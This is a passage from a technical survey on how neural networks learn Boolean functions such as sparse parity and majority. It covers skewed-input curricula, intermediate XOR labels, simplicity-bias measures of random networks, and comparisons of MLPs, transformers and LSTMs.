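x1·x2·x3 = 1/8 + ¼(z1 + z2 + z3) + ½(z1·z2 + z1·z3 + z2·z3) + z1·z2·z3.

Measured from the new averages, the target has a term for every single bit, so its leap is 1.

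In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) extend this to other functions of k bits. They give each bit its own average, drawn at random between −η and η. They prove that, for fixed k and η, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time very probably needs only about n² examples, whatever the function. The number of examples still depends strongly on k, because in the worst case the function's correlation with a single bit is of order η^(k−1), which is 0.00001 for η = 0.1 and k = 6.

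Their experiment used the target x1 + x1·x2·x3 + x1·x2·x3·x4·x5·x6, which has a leap of 3 on balanced inputs. With η = 0, the error fell quickly at first and then stalled. As they raised η to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the plateaus gradually disappeared, and training time grew more slowly with n.

Skewing the inputs to an average of 0.5 helps with parity because parity then correlates with single bits and pairs of bits, but no single skew makes every function easy. At the same average, the function z1·z2·z3 has no correlation with any single bit or pair of bits, just like the parity x1·x2·x3 on balanced inputs.

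### Curricula that start with skewed strings

A network trained only on skewed strings may not have learned parity on uniformly random ones. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) therefore trained networks first on skewed strings and then on uniformly random ones. A training schedule ordered like this is called a curriculum.

They tested the curriculum on the parity of 20 bits out of 100, using a network with 100 hidden ReLU units. In the first phase, each bit was +1 with probability 39/40. This makes the covariance between a relevant bit and the label 0.037, close to the maximum for k = 20. At a probability of 0.75, it would be 0.0000014. The network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs with the curriculum, but was still no better than chance after 25,000 epochs without it.

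During the first phase, the network learned to fit the skewed strings, but its error on uniform strings stayed at 50 percent because the two kinds of string hardly overlap. Only about one skewed string in 9,000 has five or more −1s among the 20 relevant bits, while 99.4 percent of uniform strings do. The first phase teaches the network which bits matter, but not what to output when many of them are −1. Once Cornacchia and Mossel switched to uniform strings, the error quickly fell to zero. When they reduced the skew gradually instead, the error also fell gradually.

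The starting skew can also be too strong. For the parity of 10 bits out of 100, training took more than 100,000 steps both when the starting probability of +1 was near 0.5 and when it was 0.999. At 0.999, about 90 percent of the strings are all +1s.

For even k, Cornacchia and Mossel prove that a network trained with such a curriculum can learn parity in about n³k⁸ operations, using a loss based on covariance. With the more common hinge loss, their bound is about n^19. At n = 100, that is 10^38, far more than the 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 20 of the 100 bits, so the hinge-loss bound is useful only for describing how computation grows with n.

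This curriculum requires labelled strings with any skew the experimenter wants. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, removed the advantage of choosing the skew by comparing two ways to train on the same data. A fraction ρ of their strings were skewed, averaging one −1 per 100 bits, and the rest were uniform. The curriculum began with all the strings that had at most 25 bits equal to −1, a selection that doesn't require knowing the relevant bits. Standard training used all the strings in random order.

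On the parity of 5 bits out of 100, the curriculum needed fewer examples for some values of ρ, and the advantage was largest at ρ = 0.01. At that value, a random batch of 64 strings contains fewer than one skewed string on average, so the useful signal is about 100 times weaker than in a batch of skewed strings. Detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many strings, whereas first selecting the skewed strings takes only 100 strings for each one kept.

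When ρ was very small, standard training needed a million examples, and a million purely uniform strings were also enough. In a separate test with new strings at every step, the curriculum took about the same number of steps at every ρ, while standard training took more as ρ fell. At ρ = 0.5, the curriculum was slower than standard training.

The benefit also depends on the target. The curriculum helped when the target was the parity of five bits plus half the parity of the same five bits and one more. It hardly helped when the target combined the parity of two bits with that of six. Cornacchia and Mossel describe a harder case, called a Hamming mixture. The label is the parity of one set of bits when the string has few +1s, and the parity of a different set when it has many. The network may then learn the wrong set from skewed strings. They prove that, for every curriculum with a fixed number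 of phases, noisy gradient descent fails on some Hamming mixture.

### Labels for intermediate XORs

An experimenter can also leave the inputs balanced and provide labels for the steps of the calculation. To compute the parity of eight bits, for example, one can XOR the bits in four pairs, XOR the four results in two pairs, and then XOR the last two values. These steps form a binary tree with seven labels, each the XOR of only two earlier values.

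The labels split one large search into many small ones. With 16 relevant bits out of 32, there are about 601 million possible subsets. The tree has 15 labels, and each depends on two of at most 46 earlier values, so there are at most 1,035 pairs to consider per label and 15,525 in all.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, trained a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base to compute the parity of half the bits in a string. It easily learned the task on 32 bits with the intermediate labels, but had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps without them.

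During training in this experiment, the model received the correct earlier labels as additional inputs when predicting the next one. At test time it had to use its own predictions, so an early mistake could cause later ones. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. If each of the 15 labels is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5 percent of the time.

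They also prove that a simple recurrent network can learn any function computable in polynomial time if it is given enough intermediate labels. Supplying those labels requires knowing how to calculate the function, so the theorem doesn't show that a network could discover the steps by itself. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that, without such labels, training with slightly inaccurate gradients can fail even on a finite training set, if the set is exponentially large.

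A network can also be trained to output intermediate XORs without receiving them as inputs. These extra outputs make no difference in a kernel method, because each output has its own weights on the same fixed features. In a trained network, the outputs share hidden units, so units that develop for the small XORs can help with the larger ones.

A short forum comment from 2026 describes experiments of this kind on parities of up to 16 bits. With 16 bits, the network first learned the 4-bit and 8-bit XORs in its early layers and then combined them. With 8 bits, the first layer had already partly learned the full parity, so the network did not strictly follow the tree. The comment describes unfinished work and gives no accuracies or number of runs, so it is only weak evidence.

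### Checking that a task is not easy by accident

Any of these changes can enter an experiment by accident, especially through the code that generates the strings. For example, an experimenter who wants every number of 1s to be equally common might pick the number first and then place the 1s at random. Each bit is still balanced, and so is a label that is the parity of three bits. But any two bits now have an average product of 1/3, and the label's average product is 1/3 with a relevant bit and 1/5 with an irrelevant one, so the relevant bits stand out as they do with skewed inputs.

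Drawing random integers and writing them in binary can cause a similar problem. If the integers run from 0 to 599, the first of the ten bits is 1 only 15 percent of the time. The order of the strings matters too. If a file lists all 20-bit strings in counting order and isn't shuffled, training begins on a 10-bit problem, because the first ten bits are 0 in the first 1,024 strings.

A few checks before training can catch most of these problems:

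- Calculate the average of every bit and of every product of two bits, in +1/−1 form. With 10,000 uniform strings of 100 bits, chance alone rarely produces an average above 0.035 for a single bit or 0.045 for a pair.
- Calculate the average of the label times each bit. This is no substitute for checking the inputs. In Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's skewed task, it is only 0.0016 for a relevant bit, too small to notice in 10,000 examples, while the average of each bit is an obvious 0.2.
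- If the target is not a pure parity, work out its Fourier coefficients on the relevant bits and then its leap. With 10 relevant bits there are only 1,024 coefficients.
- List every label that contributes to the loss and every value that the network receives as input, including any intermediate results.

After training, the experimenter should test the network on independent, balanced bits, even if the training strings were deliberately skewed. It also helps to run a control that trains the same network with the same settings on uniform strings in random order, with only the final parity as the label. If the control fails and the original run succeeds, some feature of the inputs, labels or order made the task easier.

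## Which Boolean functions a network favours

When several truth tables fit the training strings, the network's inductive bias determines which one it computes. One way to measure this bias is to examine untrained networks. If random weights produce some functions far more often than others, training that starts from such weights may favour the same functions.

### Sampling random networks

The method needs no labels:

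1. Choose a network design and a distribution for its weights.
2. Draw all the weights at random and calculate the output for each of the 2^n strings. The resulting column of outputs is the function f.
3. Repeat many times. The share of draws that produce f is an estimate of its prior probability, P(f).

A commenter on the forum post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* worked out the exact probabilities for one threshold unit with two inputs, with its weights and bias drawn uniformly between −a and a. The function that always outputs 1 has a probability of 13/48, OR has 2/48 and AND has 1/48. By symmetry, the function that always outputs 0 is as likely as the one that always outputs 1, so these two of the 16 functions of two bits account for 54 percent of the draws. XOR has a probability of zero because the unit cannot compute it.

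Most experiments use 7 bits, which gives 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, possible truth tables. Suppose a learner sees the labels of 64 of the 128 strings and picks uniformly at random from the 2^64 tables that fit them. Each unseen string has label 1 in half of those tables, so the learner's expected accuracy on the unseen strings is 50 percent whatever the target. To do better, a learner has to give the tables unequal probabilities.

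Even a modest sample of random networks reveals a bias, because some truth tables appear more than once. If all tables were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. Rare functions are harder to study, because if a function doesn't appear in 100 million draws, its probability is probably below 3 × 10^−8 but could be any amount smaller.

### Short descriptions and unbalanced outputs

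*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* used this method on ReLU networks. The functions that appeared most often had output columns that compress well, and the probabilities stayed below a limit that falls exponentially with complexity:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the measured complexity of the column, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

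The limit has this form because a likely function is always easy to describe. A short program that specifies the network and the sampling procedure can calculate every P(f) and give the likeliest functions the shortest code words. A function with probability 1/1,024, for example, needs a code word of about 10 bits. The shortest description of any function f is therefore at most about log2(1/P(f)) bits long, plus a constant for the program, and rearranging this gives the limit with a = 1. The argument does not show the converse, that simple functions are likely.

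The limit also does not show that networks are biased, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, add that the limit has been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. They proved that a bias exists in the simpler case of a single threshold unit with 0/1 inputs, a threshold fixed at zero, and weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative.

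The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 2 and 1, the four sign patterns give:

| Weights | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| +2, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −2, +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pattern is equally likely and gives a different number of 1s. The same is true for any n, so every number of 1s from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 1/2^n. At n = 7, the constant function 0 alone has probability 1/128. The seven functions with a single 1 together have probability 1/128, as do the far more numerous functions with 64 ones. If a coin flip decided each entry in the table, 7 percent of tables would have exactly 64 ones, and the constant function 0 would have probability 2^−128.

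Mingard, Skalse and their coauthors also proved that for infinitely wide networks, the bias toward unbalanced outputs gets stronger with each added ReLU layer. Through sampling, they often found a further preference for compressible output columns among functions with the same number of 1s. The strength of this preference varied with the distribution of the weights.

A bias toward unbalanced outputs can't explain why networks learn majority more easily than parity, because for odd n both functions output 1 on exactly half of the input strings.

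### Making the bias weaker

In the early studies, the experimenters could not change the bias much, so some other property of networks might have explained why they generalized well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, introduced a way to change the bias.

The paper measures complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which cuts the output column into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it stops being a copy of something earlier in the column. For 7-bit functions, the score is 7 times the average number of pieces from reading the column forwards and backwards. Constant functions have the lowest score, 7. The highest score among 100 million random columns was 179, according to *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper with additional results.

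The networks had 10 layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and used the tanh activation, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. The spread of the starting weights, σw, ranged from 1 to 8. In the ordered regime, where the weights are small, similar strings stay similar from layer to layer and usually get the same output. In the chaotic regime, where the weights are large, each layer magnifies small differences, so two strings that differ in one bit can get almost unrelated outputs. In infinitely wide and deep networks, all functions become equally likely as the weights grow without limit. ReLU networks don't change in this way, largely because multiplying the input to a ReLU unit by a positive number only multiplies its output by the same number.

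The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings until they fitted all of them, then tested them on the other 64. They used 1,000 random starts for each setting:

| Learner | Simple targets | Very complex targets | Complexity of the learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered network (σw = 1) | low error | poor | usually below the target's |
| Chaotic network (σw = 8) | much higher error | poor | usually above the target's |
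| Even choice among all fitting tables | chance | chance | usually very high |

The chaotic network did badly even though it still strongly favours simple functions. The researchers estimate that it makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^−39, and the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about a million times as many functions of complexity 40 as of complexity 20. In the ordered network, each function of complexity 40 is about a millionth as likely as one of complexity 20, so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. In the chaotic network, the probabilities fall too slowly to offset the growing number of functions, so it nearly always starts with a complex one.

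A second idealized learner, the K-learner, rejects any function above a chosen complexity. With 100 training strings, all the learners had the lowest error when this ceiling equalled the target's complexity. As the ceiling rose, the error of the learner that chose evenly among the allowed functions grew linearly. This matches a standard bound from learning theory, in which each doubling of the number of allowed functions adds (ln 2)/m to the error, or 0.7 percentage points for m = 100. Raising the ceiling hardly affected the ordered network, because it rarely chose the additional functions.

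Large weights might also have harmed training in some way unrelated to the prior. To check this, the researchers multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit m random examples. The result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned in both regimes. The difference in priors is therefore enough to explain most of the difference in error on these 7-bit tasks, whether or not SGD resembles random sampling more generally.

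A weaker preference for simplicity can improve performance on some tasks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) found that ReLU was close to the best choice for image classification, but that other activation functions, whose priors favour more complex functions, did better on tabular data, regression and tasks known for grokking.

### Parity has a short program and a low prior probability

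The forum post with the two-input calculation gives parity on four black-and-white pixels as an example of a simple function, since a short program can XOR the pixels together. It then summarizes the research as showing that functions with low Kolmogorov complexity take up more of the space of possible weights. A commenter called this "extremely misleading", because the experiments used a measure that captures only some ways of compressing a function. Mingard agreed that Kolmogorov complexity was not the best measure.

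Parity shows why the distinction matters. In the 2023 version of their paper, Mingard and colleagues trained the ordered network on 16 of the 32 strings of 5 bits, with several targets:

| Output column | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0011 repeated | the fourth bit | learned |
| 1001 repeated | 1 when the last two bits match, the opposite of XOR | generalized less well |
| parity | the parity of all five bits | worse than guessing |

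The Lempel-Ziv method cuts each of the first two columns into four pieces, so it cannot explain why one was easier than the other. The second column never appeared in 100 million random draws. The researchers describe it as a simple function with a low probability, and it is a sparse parity with k = 2 with the labels swapped. But its absence doesn't prove that it is less likely than the average function. There are 2^32 functions of 5 bits, so the average probability is 2.3 × 10^−10, which is too small for a sample of this size to detect.

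An error above 50 percent on parity does not indicate a fault in the experiment. Every learner is right on half of the unseen strings, on average, across all possible target functions. A learner that beats chance on simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on some others, and full parity is one of them in this experiment.

With 7 bits and 100 training strings, the same kind of network generalized well both on parity and on the function whose output column repeats 1001. Similarity can't explain the success on parity, because a nearest-neighbour rule would have been wrong on almost every unseen string. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the larger training set helped. It contained 78 percent of the strings, compared with 50 percent in the 5-bit test. But the strings were also longer, so the comparison doesn't show how much the larger training set contributed.

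### Low sensitivity as an alternative

Parity doesn't violate the upper limit on P(f), because a simple function can have any probability below that limit. One can therefore keep the claim about short descriptions by stating it only as a limit, but it then no longer predicts whether a network will learn a particular simple function.

Low sensitivity gives a more definite prediction. Mingard and colleagues report that sensitivity correlates with the logarithm of P(f), and that random networks tend to compute functions less sensitive than random truth tables. Other researchers have found a similar preference in transformers. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, so sensitivity correctly predicts that it is among the least favoured functions. Sensitivity also separates the two columns that Lempel-Ziv complexity could not. The fourth bit alone has a sensitivity of 1, and XOR of two bits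 has 2, not far below the 2.5 of a typical random function of 5 bits.

### The length of the shortest formula

Another option is a measure that matches the network's design. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a network whose weights correspond directly to a logical formula. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes how it works.

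Each hidden unit computes an AND. A weight of +1 means that a bit must be 1, −1 means that it must be 0, and 0 means that it has no effect. The output is the OR of the hidden units or its negation. An OR of ANDs is called a disjunctive normal form (DNF), and its length is the number of bits in it, counting repeats. XOR has a length of 4, because its formula is "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1". Parity of k bits needs 2^(k−1) ANDs with k bits each, so its length is k·2^(k−1).

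For two inputs and two hidden units, there are few enough networks to count them all. Each unit has nine possible pairs of weights, and the output ignores a unit whose weights are both 0. If all the weights are random, the functions have these probabilities:

| Functions | Shortest formula | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| One bit or its opposite (4 functions) | 1 | 11.1% |
| One or three outputs equal to 1, such as AND and OR (8 functions) | 2 | 5.6% |
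| Constant (2 functions) | 0 | 3.1% |
| XOR and its opposite (2 functions) | 4 | 2.5% |

At this size, XOR and its negation are already the least likely functions. The constant functions are also rare, but they dominate on longer strings. The network has at least 2^(n−1) hidden units, and a given string turns on each one with probability (2/3)^n, since every weight has to be 0 or match its bit. With 2^(n−1) units, a string turns on about 4 units on average at n = 7 and about 158 at n = 20, so the OR of the units becomes 1 for almost every string.

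Parity, by contrast, becomes extremely unlikely. At n = 4, it needs eight different ANDs, so a network with eight hidden units computes it only if each unit gets a different one. The probability of this is 8!/81^8, or 2 × 10^−11, which is about 700,000 times lower than the average probability for the 65,536 functions of four bits. The forum post used this same function as its example of a simple one.

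DNF length also gives only an upper limit on P(f), and some functions with short formulas fall well below it. Mingard proves that for parity of k bits, the logarithm of the probability falls in proportion to k·2^(n−1). Adding irrelevant bits raises n, which makes even two-bit XOR much less likely, although its shortest DNF formula still has length 4. Other functions with equally long formulas can be far more likely.

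### Weight decay and the parity of 1 to 7 bits

Mingard then trained these networks on parities of 1 to 7 bits, with n = 7 and between 16 and 96 examples. The weights can't change gradually, so training consisted of trying random changes and usually rejecting those that increased the error. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits but never did better than chance on six or seven.

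Weight decay greatly improved the results for parities of up to four bits. In this network, penalizing large weights also penalizes long formulas, because every nonzero weight in the first layer adds one bit to the formula. On four-bit parity, the network learned exactly the eight ANDs of the shortest formula. For longer parities, the penalty didn't help because even the shortest formula was too long.

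On seven-bit parity, additional examples increased the error. As with Espresso, a preference for short formulas tends to give neighbouring strings the same label, which is always wrong for full parity. The more strings the network has seen, the more often an unseen string has a seen neighbour whose label it might wrongly be given.

By contrast, the 10-layer tanh network succeeded on the same function with 100 examples. A deep network can compute XORs of earlier XORs, while a single layer of ANDs needs 64 units. The training methods also differed, so depth may not fully explain the contrast. A low prior probability in one design doesn't mean that every network will fail on parity.

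The choice of measure matters for majority too. For strings of 7 bits, the measures give:

| Function | Lempel-Ziv pieces | Sensitivity | DNF length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth bit alone | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of the last two bits | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Majority | 10 | 2.19 | 140 |
| Parity of all bits | 13 | 7 | 448 |

All three measures rank full parity as the most complex of these functions, but they differ on how far majority is from two-bit XOR. DNF length greatly overstates how hard majority is for ordinary networks. At n = 25, the shortest DNF formula for majority has 67.6 million literals, compared with 12 for a parity of three hidden bits, yet a single threshold unit can compute majority and learned it to low error from a few hundred examples. Sensitivity, by contrast, gives majority and two-bit XOR nearly the same score, although XOR requires a hidden layer.

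### A lower bound on error from noise stability

These measures describe which functions random networks produce, but they don't by themselves prove that training will fail. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error after training, based on how stable the target function's output is when noise is added to its input.

The noise stability, Stab, measures how consistent the target's output is when each bit of a random string is flipped with probability δ. It is the average product of the outputs before and after the flips, with outputs written as +1 and −1. Stab is 1 if the output never changes and 0 if the new output is unrelated to the old one. For small δ, it is about 1 − 2δS, where S is the sensitivity.

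The theorem covers gradient descent with added noise and large batches, on a target that outputs +1 and −1 equally often. After T steps, half the mean squared error is at least

1/2 − (η·T·A·√E/σ) × Stab^(1/4),

where η is the learning rate, E is the number of connections in the network, A is the allowed range of the gradient and σ is the size of the noise. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of exactly 1/2 on this scale. If the stability is small enough, training therefore achieves almost nothing.

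The stability of a parity of k bits is (1 − 2δ)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. When δ is close to 1/4, the largest value the theorem allows, this is about 2^−k, while the stability of majority on long strings stays near 1/3. The bound can therefore rule out learning long parities, but not majority.

The bound is also uninformative for short parities. With a learning rate of 0.1, 10,000 steps, 10,000 connections, and A and σ both equal to 1, the factor in front of the stability is 100,000, and the lower bound on the error stays negative until the parity has about 71 bits. At 100 bits, it gives an error of at least 0.497. The bound also doesn't account for the search for relevant bits among irrelevant ones, because the stability of a 10-bit parity is the same whether the string has 20 bits or 20,000.

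Abbe and colleagues add n irrelevant bits to the input to rule out starting weights that already compute the target. This turns full parity into a parity of half the bits, so the theorem doesn't contradict the success of ±1 starting weights on full parity.

### A choice between two rules

The same paper describes a direct way to observe a network's preference. If one bit is +1 in every training string, multiplying any term of a rule by that bit doesn't change the rule's output on the training data. Rules with and without the bit fit the examples equally well, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

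Suppose the rule is to output x2·x3 when x1 is +1, and x3·x4 when x1 is −1. If x2 is always +1 in training, x2·x3 always equals x3 there. A network that learns to output x3 in the first case makes no mistakes in training, but it is wrong on a quarter of all strings once x2 can vary.

Abbe and colleagues ran such tests with rules in which three pointer bits select a group of up to three other bits, and the output is the majority of that group. They averaged the results over 40 runs. MLPs with four hidden layers mostly learned the terms that left out the fixed bit, so their error was close to what we would expect from a preference for products of fewer bits. Transformers behaved similarly, but MLP-Mixer also learned terms that included the bit.

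The preference for fewer bits is a hypothesis that these experiments support, but it has been proved only for linear models. It conflicts with a preference for short descriptions. The paper points out that the original rule may be shorter to describe because it treats both groups of bits the same way, whereas the version without x2 needs a separate instruction for each case.

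## Comparing MLPs with transformers and recurrent networks

Most of the networks described so far are MLPs. Transformers and recurrent networks take in a bit string differently, so different parities are easy for them to learn.

### How each network reads a bit string

An MLP receives all the bits at once and has separate weights for each position. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common kind of recurrent network, reads one bit at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each. This suits full parity, because the memory only has to switch between two states whenever the next bit is 1. For a sparse parity, the LSTM also has to track its position in the string so that it can ignore the irrelevant bits. A transformer turns each bit into a vector that encodes the bit's value and position. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of the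 vectors in the string, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small MLP then processes the result. The network computes its answer from the vector at a single position. If attention spreads evenly over the string, flipping one of n bits changes the average by only about 1/n, which makes full parity difficult. For a sparse function, attention can concentrate on the few relevant positions.

A comparison on full parity alone would therefore favour LSTMs. Sparse functions depend on only a few bits, so the experimenter can add irrelevant bits without changing the rule and can calculate the best accuracy that any learner could reach on noisy data.

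### Low sensitivity in transformers

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* provides evidence that transformers are more strongly biased toward functions of low sensitivity than LSTMs are. Untrained transformers usually computed less sensitive functions than untrained LSTMs, and the difference remained after training on random labels. On the parity of 4 bits out of 40, with 30,000 training examples, transformers generalized well, while LSTMs fitted every training string but stayed near 50 percent accuracy on new ones. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalized well and transformers did not. With 20-bit inputs, both architectures learned both sparse and full parity. According to the paper, the bias toward low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parity.

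Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, gave a theoretical reason why transformers have difficulty with full parity. They proved that when strings are long, tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function usually produce a much less sensitive function. They also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The error surface around the solutions for parity became steeper as the strings got longer, but the surface around those for majority hardly changed. When they had the network output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, the surface stayed fairly flat even at about 300 bits.

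Kövér and colleagues extended the theory from average sensitivity to the sensitivity of individual strings. They proved that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some strings on which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. Majority has many such strings, but parity and the function that copies the first bit have none. All their transformers still learned to copy the first of 100 bits, but the theorem doesn't apply at that length. For a two-layer transformer with vectors of length 128, the theorem's lower bound on the number of such strings exceeds the total number of strings until the input is longer than 200 bits.

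### MLPs and transformers on the parity of half the bits

*Sometimes less is more* compares three-layer MLPs with transformers of three blocks on the parity of half the bits. Under the fixed budget, training lasts at most 10,000 steps. Under the scaled budget, the number of steps grows with the training set, from 3,000 for 2,400 strings to 300,000 for 240,000 strings, which keeps the number of passes over the data constant. The transformer's average accuracy on new draws, in percent, was:

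| Training strings | 16 bits, fixed | 18 bits, fixed | 16 bits, scaled | 18 bits, scaled | 20 bits, scaled | 22 bits, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 90.2 | 53.7 | 89.6 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 49.5 |
| 8,000 | 100 | 75.7 | 100 | 70.5 | 59.8 | 50.6 |
| 24,000 | 99.6 | 54.9 | 100 | 61.0 | 50.3 | 59.7 |
| 80,000 | 73.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 | 70.4 | 60.0 |
| 240,000 | – | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70.2 |
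| New at every step | 50.1 | 50.0 | – | – | – | – |

With 8,000 strings, both budgets allow 10,000 steps, so the difference between 75.7 and 70.5 percent at 18 bits is probably random variation between runs. Several other averages are close to 60 or 70 percent, possibly because only one or two runs in five succeeded, so small differences in the table mean little.

The MLP made better use of additional data than the transformer. In 10,000 steps, it reliably learned parities on up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. With 80,000 examples, the transformer reached only 18 bits in ten times as many steps. When trained on new strings at every step, an MLP with 2,000 parameters learned parities on up to 18 bits, while a transformer with 40,000 parameters struggled with 8.

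The advantage shifted to the transformers when some of the training labels were wrong. The MLPs often memorized these labels, while the transformers tended to learn the parity instead. More data helped the transformers cope with noise but did little to help them with longer parities.

Another test combined five weak clues with one strong one. Each weak clue was a short parity that matched the label 60 percent of the time, and the strong clue was a parity on up to 14 bits that always matched it. A majority vote of the weak clues is right 68 percent of the time. When trained on 8,000 examples, neither the MLP nor the transformer learned to use the strong clue once it was about 10 bits long, except when the weak clues had only two bits each. Training on new strings at every step improved the MLP's accuracy in every setting but often lowered the transformer's.

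### Why a smaller training set can be faster

Under the fixed budget, the transformer did best with 8,000 examples, and the paper concludes that more varied data slow a transformer's training. It finds signs of this under the scaled budget too, where training accuracy at 22 bits was 90.4 percent with 24,000 strings but only 77.1 percent with 240,000. That comparison is weak evidence because a network can raise its training accuracy by memorizing, which is harder with a larger set. The larger set gave the better result on newly drawn strings.

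The table above omits the results for 12 bits, which are more informative. Only 4,096 12-bit strings exist, so a random sample of 80,000 almost certainly contains all of them. Under the fixed budget, the transformer averaged 97.5 percent with this sample but 49.9 percent with new draws at every step, although it saw the same 4,096 strings in both cases. The number of different strings therefore can't explain the gap. One remaining difference is that the sample contains some strings more often than others and repeats that imbalance on every pass.

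Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose in *Less Data, Faster Training* that such imbalances speed up training. In a small sample, the output of a hidden unit usually has some chance correlation with the label. Repeating the sample makes the output weights grow, and larger output weights speed up learning in the hidden layer. A small set with random labels gave a similar speedup, though random labels contain no information about the parity. Adjusting the starting scale or learning rate of each layer greatly reduced the advantage of small sets.

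Liu and colleagues also found the effect in two-layer MLPs, so it isn't limited to transformers. On the parity of 6 bits out of 20, gradient descent took 1,500 steps on a fixed set of 16,384 strings and more than 2,000 steps on all 1,048,576 strings. The optimizer or the scale of the layers may explain why the MLPs in *Sometimes less is more* didn't show the slowdown.

### Unequal size and regularization

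At the same width setting, the transformers in *Sometimes less is more* had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs. The paper chose the sizes so that both architectures would succeed on some parities and fail on others. The training settings differed too:

| | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | none | 0.001 |
| Dropout | none | 10 percent |
| Gradient clipping | none reported | yes |
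| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Both dropout and weight decay discourage memorization, so they may partly explain the transformer's tolerance of noise. A fair test would use the same regularization for the MLP. The transformer's lower learning rate may also have slowed its training, although in the paper's repeats of some experiments at 0.0003, accuracy still rose and then fell as the training set grew.

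The transformer was the larger network, so the difference in size doesn't explain why it failed on longer parities. But the results come from two particular combinations of architecture, size and training settings, so they don't isolate the effect of attention.

### Flipped bits in training: transformers and LSTMs

*Trapped by simplicity* compares transformers with LSTMs of similar size, and doesn't test MLPs. The researchers trained the networks on strings with input noise (random bit flips that leave the label unchanged) and tested whether they had learned the original rule. They ran each architecture 300 times at each noise level, with random starting weights and settings. Three of the targets were the majority of 5 bits out of 20, 5 out of 40 and 3 out of 50, each with 2,000 training strings. The fourth was the parity of 4 bits out of 20, with 5,000 training strings.

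Transformers and LSTMs both learned the majorities reliably without noise. At modest noise levels, the median transformer did better than the best of the 300 LSTMs and came close to the highest accuracy possible, which noise lowers. If 10 percent of the bits are flipped, even the correct rule for a majority of five matches only 84 percent of the labels.

Transformers and LSTMs had similar success rates on parity without noise. With noise, some transformers still learned the rule, but almost no LSTMs did. The median transformer in the parity runs had 32,514 parameters and the median LSTM had 46,530, so the transformers' advantage didn't come from being larger.

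### Why parity and odd majority are special cases

A network trained on noisy strings learns to predict the original label from the altered bits. The best rule for this may differ from the rule that produced the labels. Suppose the label is the AND of two bits, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. If the altered string is 11, the original was also 11 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The best predictor therefore outputs 0 for every string, even 11.

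This can't happen with parity. If each bit flips with probability below one half, the parity changes less than half the time, so the parity of the altered bits is the best guess for every string.

Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018), in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions*, proved that majority on an odd number of bits is also self-predicting, meaning it is its own best predictor. The best predictor of majority must share three of its properties: it depends only on the number of ones, changing a 0 to a 1 never turns its output from 1 to 0, and flipping every bit flips its output. For odd n, only majority has all three. Weinberger and Shayevitz also showed that the XOR of two self-predicting functions on separate bits is self-predicting, so majority-XOR with an odd number of voting bits is too.

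If ties count as 1, majority loses this property when the number of relevant bits is even, because flipping every bit of a tied input leaves the output at 1. The table compares several targets, and the gain is how much more often the best predictor matches the noisy data than the target rule does.

| Target | Bits flipped | Best predictor on altered strings | Gain, in percentage points | Its accuracy on clean strings |
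|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of any number of bits | any share below 50% | the same parity | 0 | 100% |
| Majority of 5 | any share below 50% | majority of 5 | 0 | 100% |
| AND of 2 | 30% | always 0 | 0.5 | 75% |
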